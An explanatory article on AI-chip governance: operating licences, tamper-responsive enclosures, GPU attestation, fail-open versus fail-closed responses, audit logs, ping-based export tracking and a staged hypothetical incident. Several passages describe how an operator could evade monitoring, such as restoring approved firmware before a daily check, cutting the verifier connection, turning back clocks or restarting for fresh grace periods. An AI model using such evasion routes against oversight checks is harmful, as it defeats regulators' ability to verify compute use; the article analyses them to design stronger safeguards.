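A chip that halts because its licence has expired can be restored with a new licence, so the operator loses only time. But if an attacker destroyed every copy of the authority's signing keys, no one could issue another licence, and every chip that depended on those keys would eventually stop for good. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places.

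Some designs include a second response that is deliberately permanent. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues would put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a small extra processor that monitors the chip and can enforce rules on it. If sensors detect somebody breaking in, the device wipes its secrets, including the key with which it signs claims about itself. Without that key, the chip can no longer prove anything to a verifier. The device can optionally also destroy the AI chip by blowing many tiny fuses.

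Petrie and Aarne list two other ways to destroy the chip. A charged capacitor could send a damaging voltage through it, and would be fairly easy to add to existing hardware. A more experimental method is to ignite a thin layer of reactive material on the chip's surface. The sensors might include a fine conducting mesh in the enclosure wall that changes its electrical properties when someone cuts it. A battery could keep the sensors working when the main power is off.

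The reason for going this far is that a licence only restrains an operator who can't remove the licence check. A government that openly leaves a treaty can take its time opening the chips and disabling whatever stops them. A seal that only shows signs of tampering wouldn't prevent this, but it may be enough against a party that hides its violations and is inspected regularly. Ansari prefers this tamper-evident standard, which resembles how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear sites. It leaves the response to people, who can ask whether a technician caused the damage by accident.

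A false alarm that destroys a chip costs much more than one that halts it under a licence. Replacing an H100 costs about $31,000, over 300 times as much as leaving it idle for two days at $2 an hour. If one chip in 1,000 had a false alarm each year, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would lose about 16 of them, worth $500,000. Petrie and Aarne make rare false positives a design goal but don't give a target rate. Enclosing a whole tray or rack in one seal would increase the losses further, because one alarm could destroy all the chips inside and a larger enclosure is more likely to contain something that needs repair.

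A missing check, such as one caused by a network outage, may halt a chip but should never destroy it. The design by Petrie and colleagues prevents such destruction by keeping the tamper sensors and the destruction mechanism separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody, including hackers and regulators, can trigger them remotely.

Milder responses to suspected tampering are also possible. In the 2025 off-switch, a block that detects a voltage attack could reset its own allowance to zero. After a false alarm, the operator would then need a new licence rather than a new GPU.

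### Powering off under a treaty

Licences and sealed enclosures would take years to arrive, so the most detailed treaty proposal relies on people and power switches. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a full draft text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute thinks superintelligent AI built with current methods could cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and monitors those above $10^{22}$. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility and under continuous verification.

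Under the fail-closed rule in Article VII, hardware "must be powered off" if the treaty's technical body judges that the available methods "cannot provide sufficient assurance" that the hardware isn't doing anything prohibited. Inspectors, or some other approved method, must then keep verifying that it stays off. The draft likewise requires production to halt at any chip factory where monitoring isn't feasible or isn't in place.

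Doubt can trigger the rule without evidence of a violation. A dropped connection doesn't trigger it automatically, because the technical body must first make an assessment, and it may not conclude from a late report that its methods are inadequate. The paragraph sets no grace period and no time limit for the assessment, so a lot would depend on how the technical body used that freedom.

An operator can block a message to a chip, but it can't as easily stop an on-site inspector from seeing that the power is still on. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) relies on this when it treats a complete shutdown as dependable even if all monitoring leaves doubts, since somebody can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. The operator's cooperation still matters because it controls the switch until someone takes it away, but the other parties would at least know if it refused.

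Koopmanschap and Barten also compared eight sets of proposals for AI agreements. Four include kill switches and three include firmware licences; one of these includes both. The draft by Scher and colleagues, one of the four with a kill switch, lists remote deactivation as a possible verification tool. An executive council, made up at first of the United States and China, could then disable chips when it can't verify compliance. The council could abuse this power over other countries' clusters.

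According to the draft, remote methods are unlikely to be good enough at first because current technology probably has flaws that would let owners get around monitoring. Until better methods exist, either inspectors must stay on site continuously or the chips must stay off. The draft estimates that mechanisms able to withstand a government cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop, plus time to install. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, were more hopeful about one version of the sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor. They thought engineers could design and test it in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

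A cluster that couldn't admit inspectors might therefore stay shut down for years without failing a check. This is most likely to happen to military and intelligence data centres, for which the draft proposes more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. But automated monitoring is the part its authors trust least, so the facilities with the strongest reasons to refuse inspectors would also be the hardest to clear without them.

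## Keeping the cluster running and reviewing the records later

Under the draft treaty, a compliant cluster could stand idle for years because nobody can verify it. A fail-open rule takes the opposite risk, because it lets the cluster keep running and relies on someone finding any violation in the records later.

One reason to keep the cluster running is that a single failed check reveals little about its cause. NVIDIA's memory repair made healthy GPUs fail their checks, and a forgotten certificate renewal can do the same. NVIDIA's listed remedies range from reinstalling a driver to replacing the device. An engineer needs time to find out which one applies, and a fail-open rule lets the cluster keep working in the meantime.

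Halting can also destroy evidence. The restart that cleared the rented H100's mismatch left the cause unexplained. If an intruder's code existed only in memory, a restart would erase it, whereas investigators could still examine a running machine.

Regulators also usually know who operates a large cluster. The company has an address, a bank account and customers, so a regulator can still fine it months after finding a violation. Tax authorities similarly let companies file their own returns and audit some of them afterwards, rather than approving each payment in advance.

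Later review changes the test used for key release, $qL > D$, which weighs the chance of harm $q$ times the loss $L$ against the cost $D$ of stopping. Suppose that review can undo or make good a share $r$ of the loss. Halting is then worthwhile only when

$$q > \frac{D}{(1-r)L}.$$

Suppose the two-day halt costs \$1.6 million and a violation would do \$50 million of harm (an illustrative figure). With no review, halting is worth the cost if the chance of a violation is above 3.2%. If review could remedy 90% of the harm, the threshold rises to 32%. If review finds only half of the violations, the share of harm remedied, $r$, drops to 45% and the threshold to about 6%, so the decision depends heavily on the quality of the review.

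The argument works best for rules about reporting and counting, where the regulator can still correct the total after a late discovery. It hardly works for a training run that might end in catastrophe, or for a stolen model, where $r$ is close to zero.

### NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence

A fail-open system of this kind is already on offer. Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA made generally available in 2026, is a free monitoring service for owners and users of its data-centre GPUs. It works as follows:

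1. The operator installs a small open-source program, the agent, on each server.
2. The agent sends telemetry (readings such as temperature, power use and hardware errors) to NVIDIA's cloud, by default once a minute.
3. Once a day by default, the agent also collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service.
4. The attestation service returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence, which displays it to the operator.

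According to NVIDIA, the read-only agent collects data and doesn't change the server's configuration, so a GPU that fails its check keeps working. The service is optional, and NVIDIA said when announcing it that its GPUs have no kill switches.

The operator can change the daily interval. NVIDIA's *Configuration* gives a minimum of five minutes and no maximum, and includes a setting that turns attestation off. With daily checks, altered firmware could run for almost 24 hours before anyone noticed, and an attacker who restored the approved version before the next check might never cause a failed result. Checking every five minutes would shorten that period, but a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would produce about 4.7 million results a day.

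NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes a status page for each server that includes the GPU integrity check. A separate page lists the alerts that make a server "Unhealthy", but the guide doesn't specify whether a failed integrity check is one of them. It mentions "security alerts" among the non-critical issues that a healthy server can have. The operator can also download a report with the integrity status of the whole fleet.

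The operator can choose to receive any alert by email, on Slack or through a webhook, which automatically sends a message to another program. NVIDIA leaves the choice of whether to fail closed to the operator, who could perhaps do so by having that program stop sending jobs to the server.

NVIDIA's *Inventory* describes a view of past alerts that keeps problems visible after someone has resolved them. A reviewer on Monday can still see a fault that lasted an hour on Sunday.

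The record is weak evidence for an outsider, though. The operator can mute a type of alert for the entire fleet and change how long NVIDIA keeps the data. NVIDIA's *Usage* describes a command that removes the agent's credentials, after which the agent sends nothing until the operator enrols it again. The agent also reports each server's location using a label the operator configured. These are not defects in a tool for monitoring one's own machines, but they mean a regulator couldn't rely on it to monitor an operator.

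Outages are a problem even with an honest operator. By default, each export covers only the last minute of readings, and the agent retries a failed export three times. An outage that outlasts those retries would probably leave a gap in NVIDIA's copy, and the agent keeps its own copy of readings and events for only 24 hours.

The service also attests only the two newer GPU generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, although it monitors the H100's generation too. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* limits attestation to machines that are not in confidential-computing mode, so the record covers GPUs that would not receive a key under NVIDIA's key-release design.

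### What makes a record worth reviewing

A reviewer who doesn't trust the operator needs log entries that the operator couldn't have written. A signed attestation result meets this need fairly well, since under NVIDIA's specification it also names its issuer and includes the random number for that check. Ordinary telemetry is easier to fake because software on the operator's own server compiles it.

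The record also needs an entry for every check that should have happened. If the verifier was unreachable at 14:00, the log should have a line for 14:00 with "no result" and the reason, if known. If the log contains only the results that arrived, an operator can make it look cleaner by disconnecting the verifier.

A method called a hash chain makes it hard to remove such lines afterwards. Each entry $r_t$ goes into a hash together with the hash of everything before it:

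$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}, r_t)$$

Changing or deleting an entry changes $h_t$ and every later hash. If a regulator receives the latest hash each night (32 bytes with a common hash function), the operator can't rewrite last week's log without producing a mismatch. This partly addresses Saltzer and Schroeder's worry that a clever attacker will erase the traces. It doesn't prevent someone from destroying the whole log, but the regulator would still know that a log had existed.

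Signed results and marked gaps still leave out what the chips computed. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to find that out afterwards, for rules on large training runs. In outline:

1. At occasional moments, firmware on the chip takes a snapshot of the model weights in its memory and stores a hash of it. The hash reveals practically nothing about the weights.
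2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the code and saved copies of the model.
3. Inspectors later collect the hashes from a sample of chips.
4. For each hash, the developer has to show the training run that it came from.
5. Inspectors check the explanation by repeating short stretches of the training and comparing the results.

A hash that matches no declared run is a sign of undeclared training. The developer can't invent a harmless run afterwards to explain it, because finding different weights with the same hash is infeasible.

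The scheme requires honest developers to keep careful records. The hashes match only if the weights are identical, so the developer must either save the weights at each snapshot or be able to recompute them exactly. A developer that had lost some files would look the same as one that was hiding something.

Inspectors wouldn't have to read every chip. If a hidden run used a fraction $f$ of the cluster and left at least one hash on each chip it used, then reading $k$ chips at random would find it with probability

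$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

If a run uses 5% of the chips, inspectors who read 59 chips chosen at random have a 95% chance of including at least one that the run used. In a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, the run would occupy about 820, and the inspectors would read fewer than one chip in 250.

The weak point is that the chip's own firmware writes the hashes. This may not matter much after a missing check, because the firmware is probably still the approved version and a pass the next day gives some reassurance. After a failed check, someone may have altered the firmware that keeps the log, so a reviewer would want a trace from outside the chip.

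The guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne proposed in 2025 could keep the records for later review. It would have access to the chip's workload data and an accurate clock, and its proposed uses range from basic auditing to automated checks of complicated rules. With automated checks, the developer wouldn't need to show the model to an auditor. A device that only keeps records could also omit the mechanism that destroys the chip, since Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verifying past use.

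Software could be ready sooner than firmware or hardware, but it is easier to modify or replace. Petrie and Aarne report that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are working on credible records of how a model was trained, using protected areas of the CPUs that manage the GPUs.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider all of these sources of evidence together. Besides logs on the chips, they suggest devices that copy the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The sensors make it possible to check whether the declared work accounts for the cluster's activity. If a developer declares work that would use 60% of a cluster's capacity, but the power meters show the cluster running at full capacity for a month, the other 40% needs explaining, whatever the chips' logs contain.

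Much of this doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that both the on-chip and off-chip methods could be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. The open problems they list include detecting data and code crafted to pass a partial re-run, and estimating how much power a given workload should use. For now, reviewers can establish fairly well which firmware a GPU was running, but not what computations it performed.

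### Flight recorders and the "all OK" signal

A detailed record is sensitive. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports location checks on exported chips, calls the operational data that companies like NVIDIA already collect from customers "far more invasive" than a chip's location. Minute-by-minute power readings might let a rival estimate the size of a training run and guess when it will finish.

One option is to keep the log on site, as an aircraft keeps its flight recorder, and let outsiders read it only after something has gone wrong. The regulator would hold the nightly hash, so it could tell whether the log was complete without having seen any of it. NVIDIA's agent has an offline mode that writes telemetry to local files, but the operator chooses the folder and the duration, and nothing in the documentation indicates that the files are signed or protected against editing.

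The regulator could also receive the full log after a six-month delay, when the model has been released or abandoned and the details are worth less to a competitor. But it would then learn of a violation up to six months late. That delay seems tolerable for a rule about reporting how much computing a company used, but far too long for a rule meant to stop a dangerous model from being finished.

A regular "all OK" signal could shorten the delay while revealing very little. A protected device in the cluster checks whether the rules are being followed. Only if every check passes does it send the regulator a short signed message with the time and a fresh random number. An investigation starts when an expected message doesn't arrive.

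The design resembles an operating licence, except that the cluster sends the message to the regulator instead of receiving one. A chip stops if its licence doesn't arrive, but under this design the cluster keeps running if the regulator doesn't receive an "all OK", and a person follows up by phone.

As with key release, the operator gains nothing by blocking the message, because a missing message has the same effect as a failed check. But the regulator has to ask for the local log to learn whether the device found a violation or only lost its connection.

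An operator might refuse to hand over the log. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate a procedural violation, and that inspectors could presume it points to a real violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Under such an agreement, silence alone would prove nothing, but a silent operator who also turned inspectors away would be in breach, even if nobody ever learned what the chips had been doing.

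In a large cluster, a message giving the number of servers that passed their check would be more useful than an "all OK" sent only when every server has passed. Suppose each of 2,048 servers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing its check on a given day for innocent reasons. The cluster would then send no "all OK" on about 87% of days, and the regulator would soon stop following up. A count would show about two servers missing on a typical day, so a day with 300 missing would stand out.

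### A missing reply as a lead for inspectors

Export enforcement raises the same question of what to do when no response arrives. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers brought in over 450,000 in 2024 and 2025, by one estimate. In October 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published *Tracking AI Chips*, a report on ways to check where exported chips are.

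In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote the report with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They judged whether each of five kinds of method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and a method based on pings met all four criteria. The others, including video inspections and satellite positioning, did not meet the security criterion, and some had other problems.

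In the ping method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about $v$ = 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives after $t$ seconds puts the chip within a distance

$$d \le \frac{vt}{2}.$$

A reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow network increases the reply time $t$, which only widens the circle in which the chip could be. If no reply comes, the chip could be anywhere, including where it should be.

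Feldgoise says such checks are meant to produce leads. They flag chips that seem to be outside their intended location, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, investigates. A missing reply is also a reason to investigate, but it falls well short of verification, which IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes as information that determines "with a high degree of confidence" whether someone has broken the export rules.

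Treating a missed response as proof of smuggling would often be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a million exported chips should respond each month. Of these, 1% fail to respond because somebody has unplugged them, sent them for repair or stored them as spares, and another 1,000 fail to do so because smugglers have them. Only one in 11 of the 11,000 unresponsive chips would be smuggled, so an automatic shutdown would be wrong ten times out of 11. Ignoring missed responses would be no better, since smugglers would disconnect their chips.

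Inspectors can improve on those odds by looking for patterns. If one chip stops reporting in a rack of working ones, it is most likely broken. If all 2,000 chips in a shipment stop reporting in the week after delivery, inspectors should visit the warehouse. This approach suits the bureau's goal, which Feldgoise describes as finding and disrupting large smuggling rings. Feldgoise considers complete prevention impossible.

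Pings followed by a few physical inspections also seem cheaper than relying on inspections. The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. On its *export controls* page, CSET therefore recommends a ping system supplemented by small numbers of physical inspections.

If a missing ping points to a smuggled chip, the lead stays useful for some time, because the chip is still in the wrong country a month later. A missing attestation result is harder to follow up because the training run ends, and an inspector who visits the cluster afterward may find compliant firmware and idle GPUs. The follow-up therefore depends on the record.

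### What later review depends on

The records must be kept until they are reviewed. NVIDIA's cloud keeps Fleet Intelligence data for 365 days by default, which is long enough for a yearly inspection if it happens on time. The agent's local copy lasts only 24 hours, which is too short to arrange an inspection. An operator under suspicion also shouldn't control when the records are deleted, so someone else must hold at least one copy or its hash.

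Someone also has to read the records. In NVIDIA's design, the operator's own staff read them, and they will give overheating GPUs a much higher priority than treaty violations. A public agency may not have enough staff for the work. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau of Industry and Security's resources as "extremely constrained", and the bureau would already have leads from chip tracking to follow. Software can separate a few hundred failures from millions of passes, but a person still has to call the operator, weigh the explanation and sometimes travel to the site.

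Those visits should come with little warning. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blogger's reading of the US chip-tracking bill, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill provides for "periodic" inspections. People who know the inspection date can move incriminating equipment out beforehand. An operator with a month's notice could likewise prepare a story for every gap in its log.

Finally, there must be a penalty for violations found in the records, or the review only documents what went wrong. Whether a penalty would deter a dishonest operator is a separate question. A domestic regulator can fine a company or withdraw its permit, but a government that finds a nine-day gap in a treaty partner's log has no court to appeal to. The two governments would need to agree beforehand on how either may respond to a gap of that length.

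## Waiting, isolating or slowing down before halting

Two governments that can agree on how to respond to a nine-day gap could also agree on what should happen in the first ten minutes. Failing open and failing closed are the two ends of a range. Between them, a cluster can work through a series of responses, each more disruptive than the last, depending on what went wrong and how long it has lasted. One reasonable version has six steps:

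| Step | After a missing check | After a failed check |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Ask again for several minutes, by another route if there is one | Ask for one fresh report, and keep both |
| Use cached data | Complete the check on site | Skip, since the verifier already had its data |
| Run within a grace period | Keep working for some hours after the last pass | Skip, or allow a few minutes to save the job |
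| Isolate | Block the site's outgoing data when the grace period ends | Remove the server from the cluster at once |
| Reduce capacity | Allow only small clusters or approved workloads | Rarely useful, because altered firmware may ignore the limit |
| Halt | After a day or more | When nobody can find an innocent cause |

### Why a missing check gets more patience

Waiting is useful after a missing check because most network faults clear up, and the next report then shows what state the GPU is in. Waiting after a failed check provides no new information, since an altered GPU will still be altered four hours later, so it is more useful to get a fresh report and have an engineer look at the GPU.

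One verifier serves the whole cluster, so when it goes down, every server misses its check, and isolating them all would amount to a halt. A failed check, by contrast, usually involves one server, which the operator can replace with a spare.

If 300 servers fail with the same mismatch the morning after a driver upgrade, the upgrade is probably the cause, and the operator should go back to the old driver. But the failures would look the same if the operator had installed altered firmware on those servers, so the regulator shouldn't accept the upgrade as the explanation until the servers pass attestation again.

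Retries need limits too. If 2,048 servers all retry in the same second, they may overload a recovering verifier, so each should wait for a random interval first. A later pass shouldn't erase an earlier failure. The rented H100 that failed, passed and failed again would have looked healthy after the pass to anyone who saw only its latest result.

Some negative attestation results are less serious than others. NVIDIA's attestation result has a warning field for a certificate revoked with the reason "CERT_HOLD". In certificate standards, a hold is a suspension that the issuer can lift, so isolating the server seems appropriate. If NVIDIA has revoked a driver or firmware outright, it tells the user to switch to a version it hasn't revoked, and there is no point in waiting.

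### Completing the check with cached data

A verifier needs reference values and certificate status from outside the site. If the site keeps copies of both, checks can continue when the connection fails. These are still real checks, because the GPU signs a new report each time and only the data used to judge the report is old.

NVIDIA offers software for this called Trust Outpost. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends it for sites cut off from the internet and for organisations with strict rules about where their data goes. NVIDIA's *Integration Options* compares three ways to run attestation, and rates Trust Outpost as the least dependent on the network but the most complex to operate. It rates NVIDIA's own cloud verifier as the most secure.

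The remaining option, a local verifier, still fetches reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA, even though NVIDIA advertises it as having "zero network dependencies after setup". Without a cache, it would therefore probably fail in the same outage as the cloud verifier.

A site that caches certificate status may miss a recent revocation. Suppose thieves extract the signing keys from a batch of GPUs, and NVIDIA revokes the certificates at 10:00. A cluster that last fetched the certificates' status at 09:00 will keep accepting those GPUs until it fetches a new status or the cached one expires.

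Each answer carries a signed expiry time, which limits the damage. In NVIDIA's sample answer, the certificate is "good" and the answer is valid for exactly 24 hours, so the cluster could accept a revoked GPU for another 23. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* documents a cache for these answers (OCSP is the protocol that delivers them). If the user sets a lifetime $T$, and the answer has $E$ hours left before it expires, the cache keeps it for

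$$\min(T, E).$$

Choosing $T$ means trading tolerance of outages against quick response to revocations. If $T$ is one hour, a revocation reaches the cluster within an hour, but the cache also empties within an hour of an outage starting. Setting $T$ to 24 hours may let the cluster survive a day-long outage, but its cached answers are then 12 hours old on average on an ordinary day.

An operator could avoid most of this trade-off by fetching a new answer every hour and discarding the old one only when it expires. Normally, no answer would be more than an hour old, and when an outage began, the cached answer would still be valid for at least 23 hours. The documented cache has a single lifetime setting for both refresh and expiry, so the operator would have to add the early refresh.

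Reference values have no equivalent time limit. According to IETF's notes on NVIDIA's service, its replies don't specify how long to keep them, so each client has to decide. An old copy does less harm here, because each manifest describes one version of one component and NVIDIA can withdraw it by revoking its certificate. A missing manifest is the more likely problem. If an operator installs a newly released driver and loses the connection before its manifest is cached, the on-site verifier has no reference values to compare the driver with.

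NVIDIA's terms for confidential computing, last modified in September 2026, require cloud companies that cache results for their own customers to publish how often they refresh the cache, to warn that NVIDIA may update its data more often, and to pass on revocations promptly. The terms also forbid them from blocking customers from querying NVIDIA directly, so a suspicious customer can compare the cached answer with NVIDIA's.

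A regulator would need stronger protection than a contract, because the operator could run a false verifier or turn back the clock so that an expired answer looked valid. The on-site verifier and its clock would have to be inside sealed hardware that the operator can't alter.

### Continuing in the last good state

Once the cached answers expire, the cluster can rely only on its last successful attestation. Reliability engineers often let a system continue from its last known good state when it loses contact with the service that directs it. Weiss and Furr, in Amazon Web Services' *Static stability using Availability Zones*, call a design statically stable if it keeps working as before when something it depends on fails. In their example, if the system that launches Amazon's rented virtual machines breaks down, existing machines keep running, though they may miss updates.

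A cluster can handle a verifier outage the same way. Servers that passed at 08:00 keep working, while new and restarted servers wait. The operator freezes everything that attestation measures, so no one installs a driver or changes a setting until checks resume. Static stability also requires spare servers that passed their checks before the outage, because an unchecked spare can't join during it.

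Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020) describes this choice as a conflict between reliability and security. A server that can't load its list of permitted users can let everyone in, which favours reliability, or keep everyone out, which favours security. The book advises each organisation to decide first on the minimum security it won't give up, and then to make the services that provide it reliable enough. For a cluster, that minimum might be that every server must pass a check before it gets a decryption key or rejoins after a restart.

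How long a pass remains good evidence depends on how often servers change. Suppose an approved server enters an unapproved state once every 1,000 days on average. The chance that it has done so is about 1 in 6,000 four hours after a pass and about 1 in 110 after nine days. By that measure, a grace period of several hours is very safe.

But the calculation assumes that the outage and the change are unrelated. Amazon's engineers were designing for broken equipment, whereas an operator may cut the connection in order to change the firmware. A grace period therefore needs a fixed end, even though the evidence from an honest cluster goes out of date slowly.

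### Isolating a server

An isolated server can't exchange data with the rest of the cluster, but it stays on, so investigators can still examine its memory. Operators can already isolate a server through their network switches and scheduling software. An outsider who doesn't trust the operator needs a method that doesn't depend on either.

Petrie and Aarne describe one as part of their guarantee-processor design:

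1. The operator declares which devices need to exchange data.
2. The guarantee processor beside each chip asks an outside governance system for permission to send data to the devices on its list.
3. The system returns a signed approval and the public keys of those devices. It can also set a time limit.
4. Each processor creates a session key and encrypts a copy for every approved recipient.
5. Recipients decrypt the key and use it to read the sender's data.

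The governance system isolates a server by refusing to approve it. The other devices then don't send it their keys or accept its data. If approvals expired after a set time, the system could isolate a server during a run as well as at the start.

The isolated server may still hold old keys, though. AI chips often send the same data to many others, so the design gives each sender one key for all its recipients. The server's neighbours should replace their keys, because a compromised server could use the old ones to read or forge their traffic.

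When a whole site has lost its verifier, isolating the site makes more sense than isolating each server. Training could continue on data already in the building, while a sealed gateway held back the new weights until the servers passed attestation again. This would stop anyone from taking a model out in the meantime, but training could still produce a dangerous model, and the operator would have to accept a gateway it didn't control.

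### Smaller clusters and slower chips

Petrie and colleagues propose a reduced mode for chips whose operating licence or rules have expired. Such a chip would fall back to a "baseline ruleset", which they compare to a bill of rights because it permits some computing that no authority can take away. It could permit two sorts of work:

- **Small clusters.** The chip may run anything, provided that it belongs to a cluster too small to do something highly dangerous. The guarantee processors also have to confirm that the cluster's outside connection is slow, or the owner could join many small clusters into a large one.
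- **Approved workloads.** The chip may run specific programs that the authorities have signed as safe, in a cluster of any permitted configuration. One might be a particular model with particular safeguards, or a common scientific simulation.

If the authorities signed the most popular models, most chips that answer users' requests could run without a licence, and companies would need licences mainly for development. An expired licence would then interrupt a training run but not a hospital's chatbot, which would remove much of the objection to halting live services.

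Petrie and colleagues would also let a chip run in a restricted mode when it can't confirm its location because a trusted landmark doesn't answer its ping. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using encrypted connections to limit how many chips can work together. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists "compute caps on unattested workloads" as a defence against people who strip safeguards from published models or misuse them on a large scale.

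Petrie and Aarne consider a fallback that slows the chip down, but they point out that the permitted speed is hard to choose. If it is too high, losing the licence hardly matters, and if it is too low, the guaranteed minimum is worth almost nothing.

Some arithmetic suggests that limiting cluster size would restrain training better than throttling does. Assume that an H100 manages $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second in training. A cluster of 16,384, throttled to a tenth of its speed, would reach the draft treaty's ban on runs above $10^{24}$ operations after

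$$\frac{10^{24}}{0.1 \times 16{,}384 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 18 days. A group of eight H100s at full speed would need almost ten years. Meanwhile, the throttled cluster could answer only a tenth as many users, whereas separate groups of eight could serve nearly as many as before if the model fits on one server. Throttling therefore does more damage to the honest service and less to the forbidden run.

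The main objection to baseline rulesets is that nobody can reliably fix them. A chip normally needs a licence to keep running, and the licence can require a minimum firmware version, so the owner has to install fixes. But an owner who is content with the baseline doesn't need a licence and can ignore them. Petrie and Aarne call this "a major downside", since a security hole in the baseline would stay open unless users cooperated.

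Approved workloads have a similar weakness, because people may discover what a model can do only long after its release, when every chip may already have a permanent right to run it. A rule on cluster size could also go out of date if researchers found a way to train large models over slow connections. The authorities could give the baseline an expiry date, but that would restore the power to switch everything off, which the baseline exists to limit. Keeping the baseline very small seems the better compromise, because fewer permissions mean fewer possible flaws.

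Some lapses needn't trigger the fallback. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that each set of rules should last about three months. If the states that approve updates can't agree on a new set, a majority could extend the current one, so the chips would continue under the last rules everyone had accepted. The extension still has to reach the chips, and for closed clusters Petrie and Aarne suggest using a data diode to deliver it, a link that physically carries data in only one direction.

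### Virtual GPUs without a licence

NVIDIA already sells virtual-GPU software that slows down in stages when it can't get a licence. The software divides a physical GPU among several virtual machines, each of which borrows a licence from a server when it starts and returns it when it shuts down. The licences are for collecting payment, but attestation raises the same problem of what to do when the server doesn't answer.

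According to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, a machine that starts without a licence goes through three stages:

| Time since start-up | What the machine can do |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | Everything, at full capability |
| 20 minutes to 24 hours | Graphics at no more than 15 frames a second, with reduced performance in CUDA, the NVIDIA software that most AI programs use |
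| After 24 hours | Graphics at no more than 3 frames a second; CUDA stops working |

AI work on a machine without a licence gets a 20-minute grace period, runs in a reduced mode for most of a day, and then halts. NVIDIA's *About GRID Licensing Reference* explains that the machine recovers as soon as it obtains a licence. For some uses, NVIDIA relies on the contract instead of enforcing licensing in software. The status command then reports the product as licensed even though no machine has checked out a licence.

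NVIDIA can be lenient because a customer who cheats for a day costs it only a day's licence fee. The timings are therefore weak evidence of how long a regulator should wait, but they show that a large supplier can run staged restrictions in ordinary data centres. The faults its customers have met are also instructive.

NVIDIA's licence server refuses a machine whose clock differs from its own by more than ten minutes, to guard against users who turn the clock back. A common cause of such a difference is that one of the clocks missed the change to or from daylight saving time. An attestation system with the same guard could have many missing checks at once, twice a year.

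Another fault appeared when operators moved a licence server to a new machine. Licences that customers had borrowed before the move could no longer renew but stayed active, so the system failed open by accident. NVIDIA has also added ways to avoid depending on one server, including a second server that takes over when the first fails and, for machines without a network connection, a licence file stored locally.

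An attestation policy should time its stages from the last successful check. NVIDIA's stages run from when the machine boots and loads its driver, so a dishonest operator could apparently get another 20 minutes at full capability with each restart. Timing from the last successful check would prevent this, as long as the record of that check survives a restart.

### One incident, hour by hour

A hypothetical cluster has 2,048 servers with eight GPUs each. It uses 1,800 servers to train a model and 200 to answer users' requests with an approved model that fits on one server. The other 48 are spares. The servers attest every hour to an outside verifier, and a sealed on-site verifier refreshes its cached data hourly. The policy allows a grace period of four hours after the last successful attestation, then four hours of isolation and 24 hours of reduced capacity.

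- **Tuesday, 09:00.** Every server passes. The on-site cache receives certificate answers that are valid for 24 hours.
- **09:20.** The company that runs the outside services suspends the operator's access key over an invoice that the operator has in fact paid. Nobody notices.
- **10:00.** All 2,048 checks go missing. The servers retry for ten minutes.
- **10:10.** The on-site verifier takes over with cached data. It passes 2,047 servers, but one training server has a firmware mismatch.
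- **10:15.** A fresh report from that server shows the same mismatch. Staff save both reports and isolate the server, leaving it switched on. The training job stops.
- **10:40.** Training resumes with a spare, from a copy saved at 09:45. The job has lost 55 minutes, worth about \$26,000 at \$2 per GPU-hour.
- **Wednesday, 08:00.** Every remaining server passes on cached data for the last time. Nearly 40 have restarted since the outage began, and each rejoined after an on-site check.
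- **09:00.** The cached certificate answers expire, so checks go missing again. The operator freezes all changes. From now on, a server that restarts can't rejoin, and a spare that passed at 08:00 takes its place.
- **12:00.** The grace period ends. Training continues, but the gateway blocks the new weights from leaving the site. Users still get answers, at a limited data rate.
- **16:00.** The cluster drops to reduced capacity. The training job saves a copy and stops, while the 200 servers that answer users continue with their approved model.
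- **Thursday, 16:00.** The remaining servers halt. The regulator and a second body have both signed the order, in line with the advice of Baker and colleagues to require several parties' approval for enforcement.
- **Friday, 10:00.** The company restores the access key. The servers pass and go back to work.

The halts on Wednesday and Thursday cost about \$1.3 million in idle GPUs. A strict fail-closed rule would have stopped everything on Tuesday morning, costing about \$2.3 million and leaving users without service for three days instead of 18 hours. The cache accounts for most of the saving, because it allowed nearly a day of checks to run that would otherwise have been missed. Those checks also revealed the firmware mismatch, which would have gone undetected if the cluster had kept running on its last good result.

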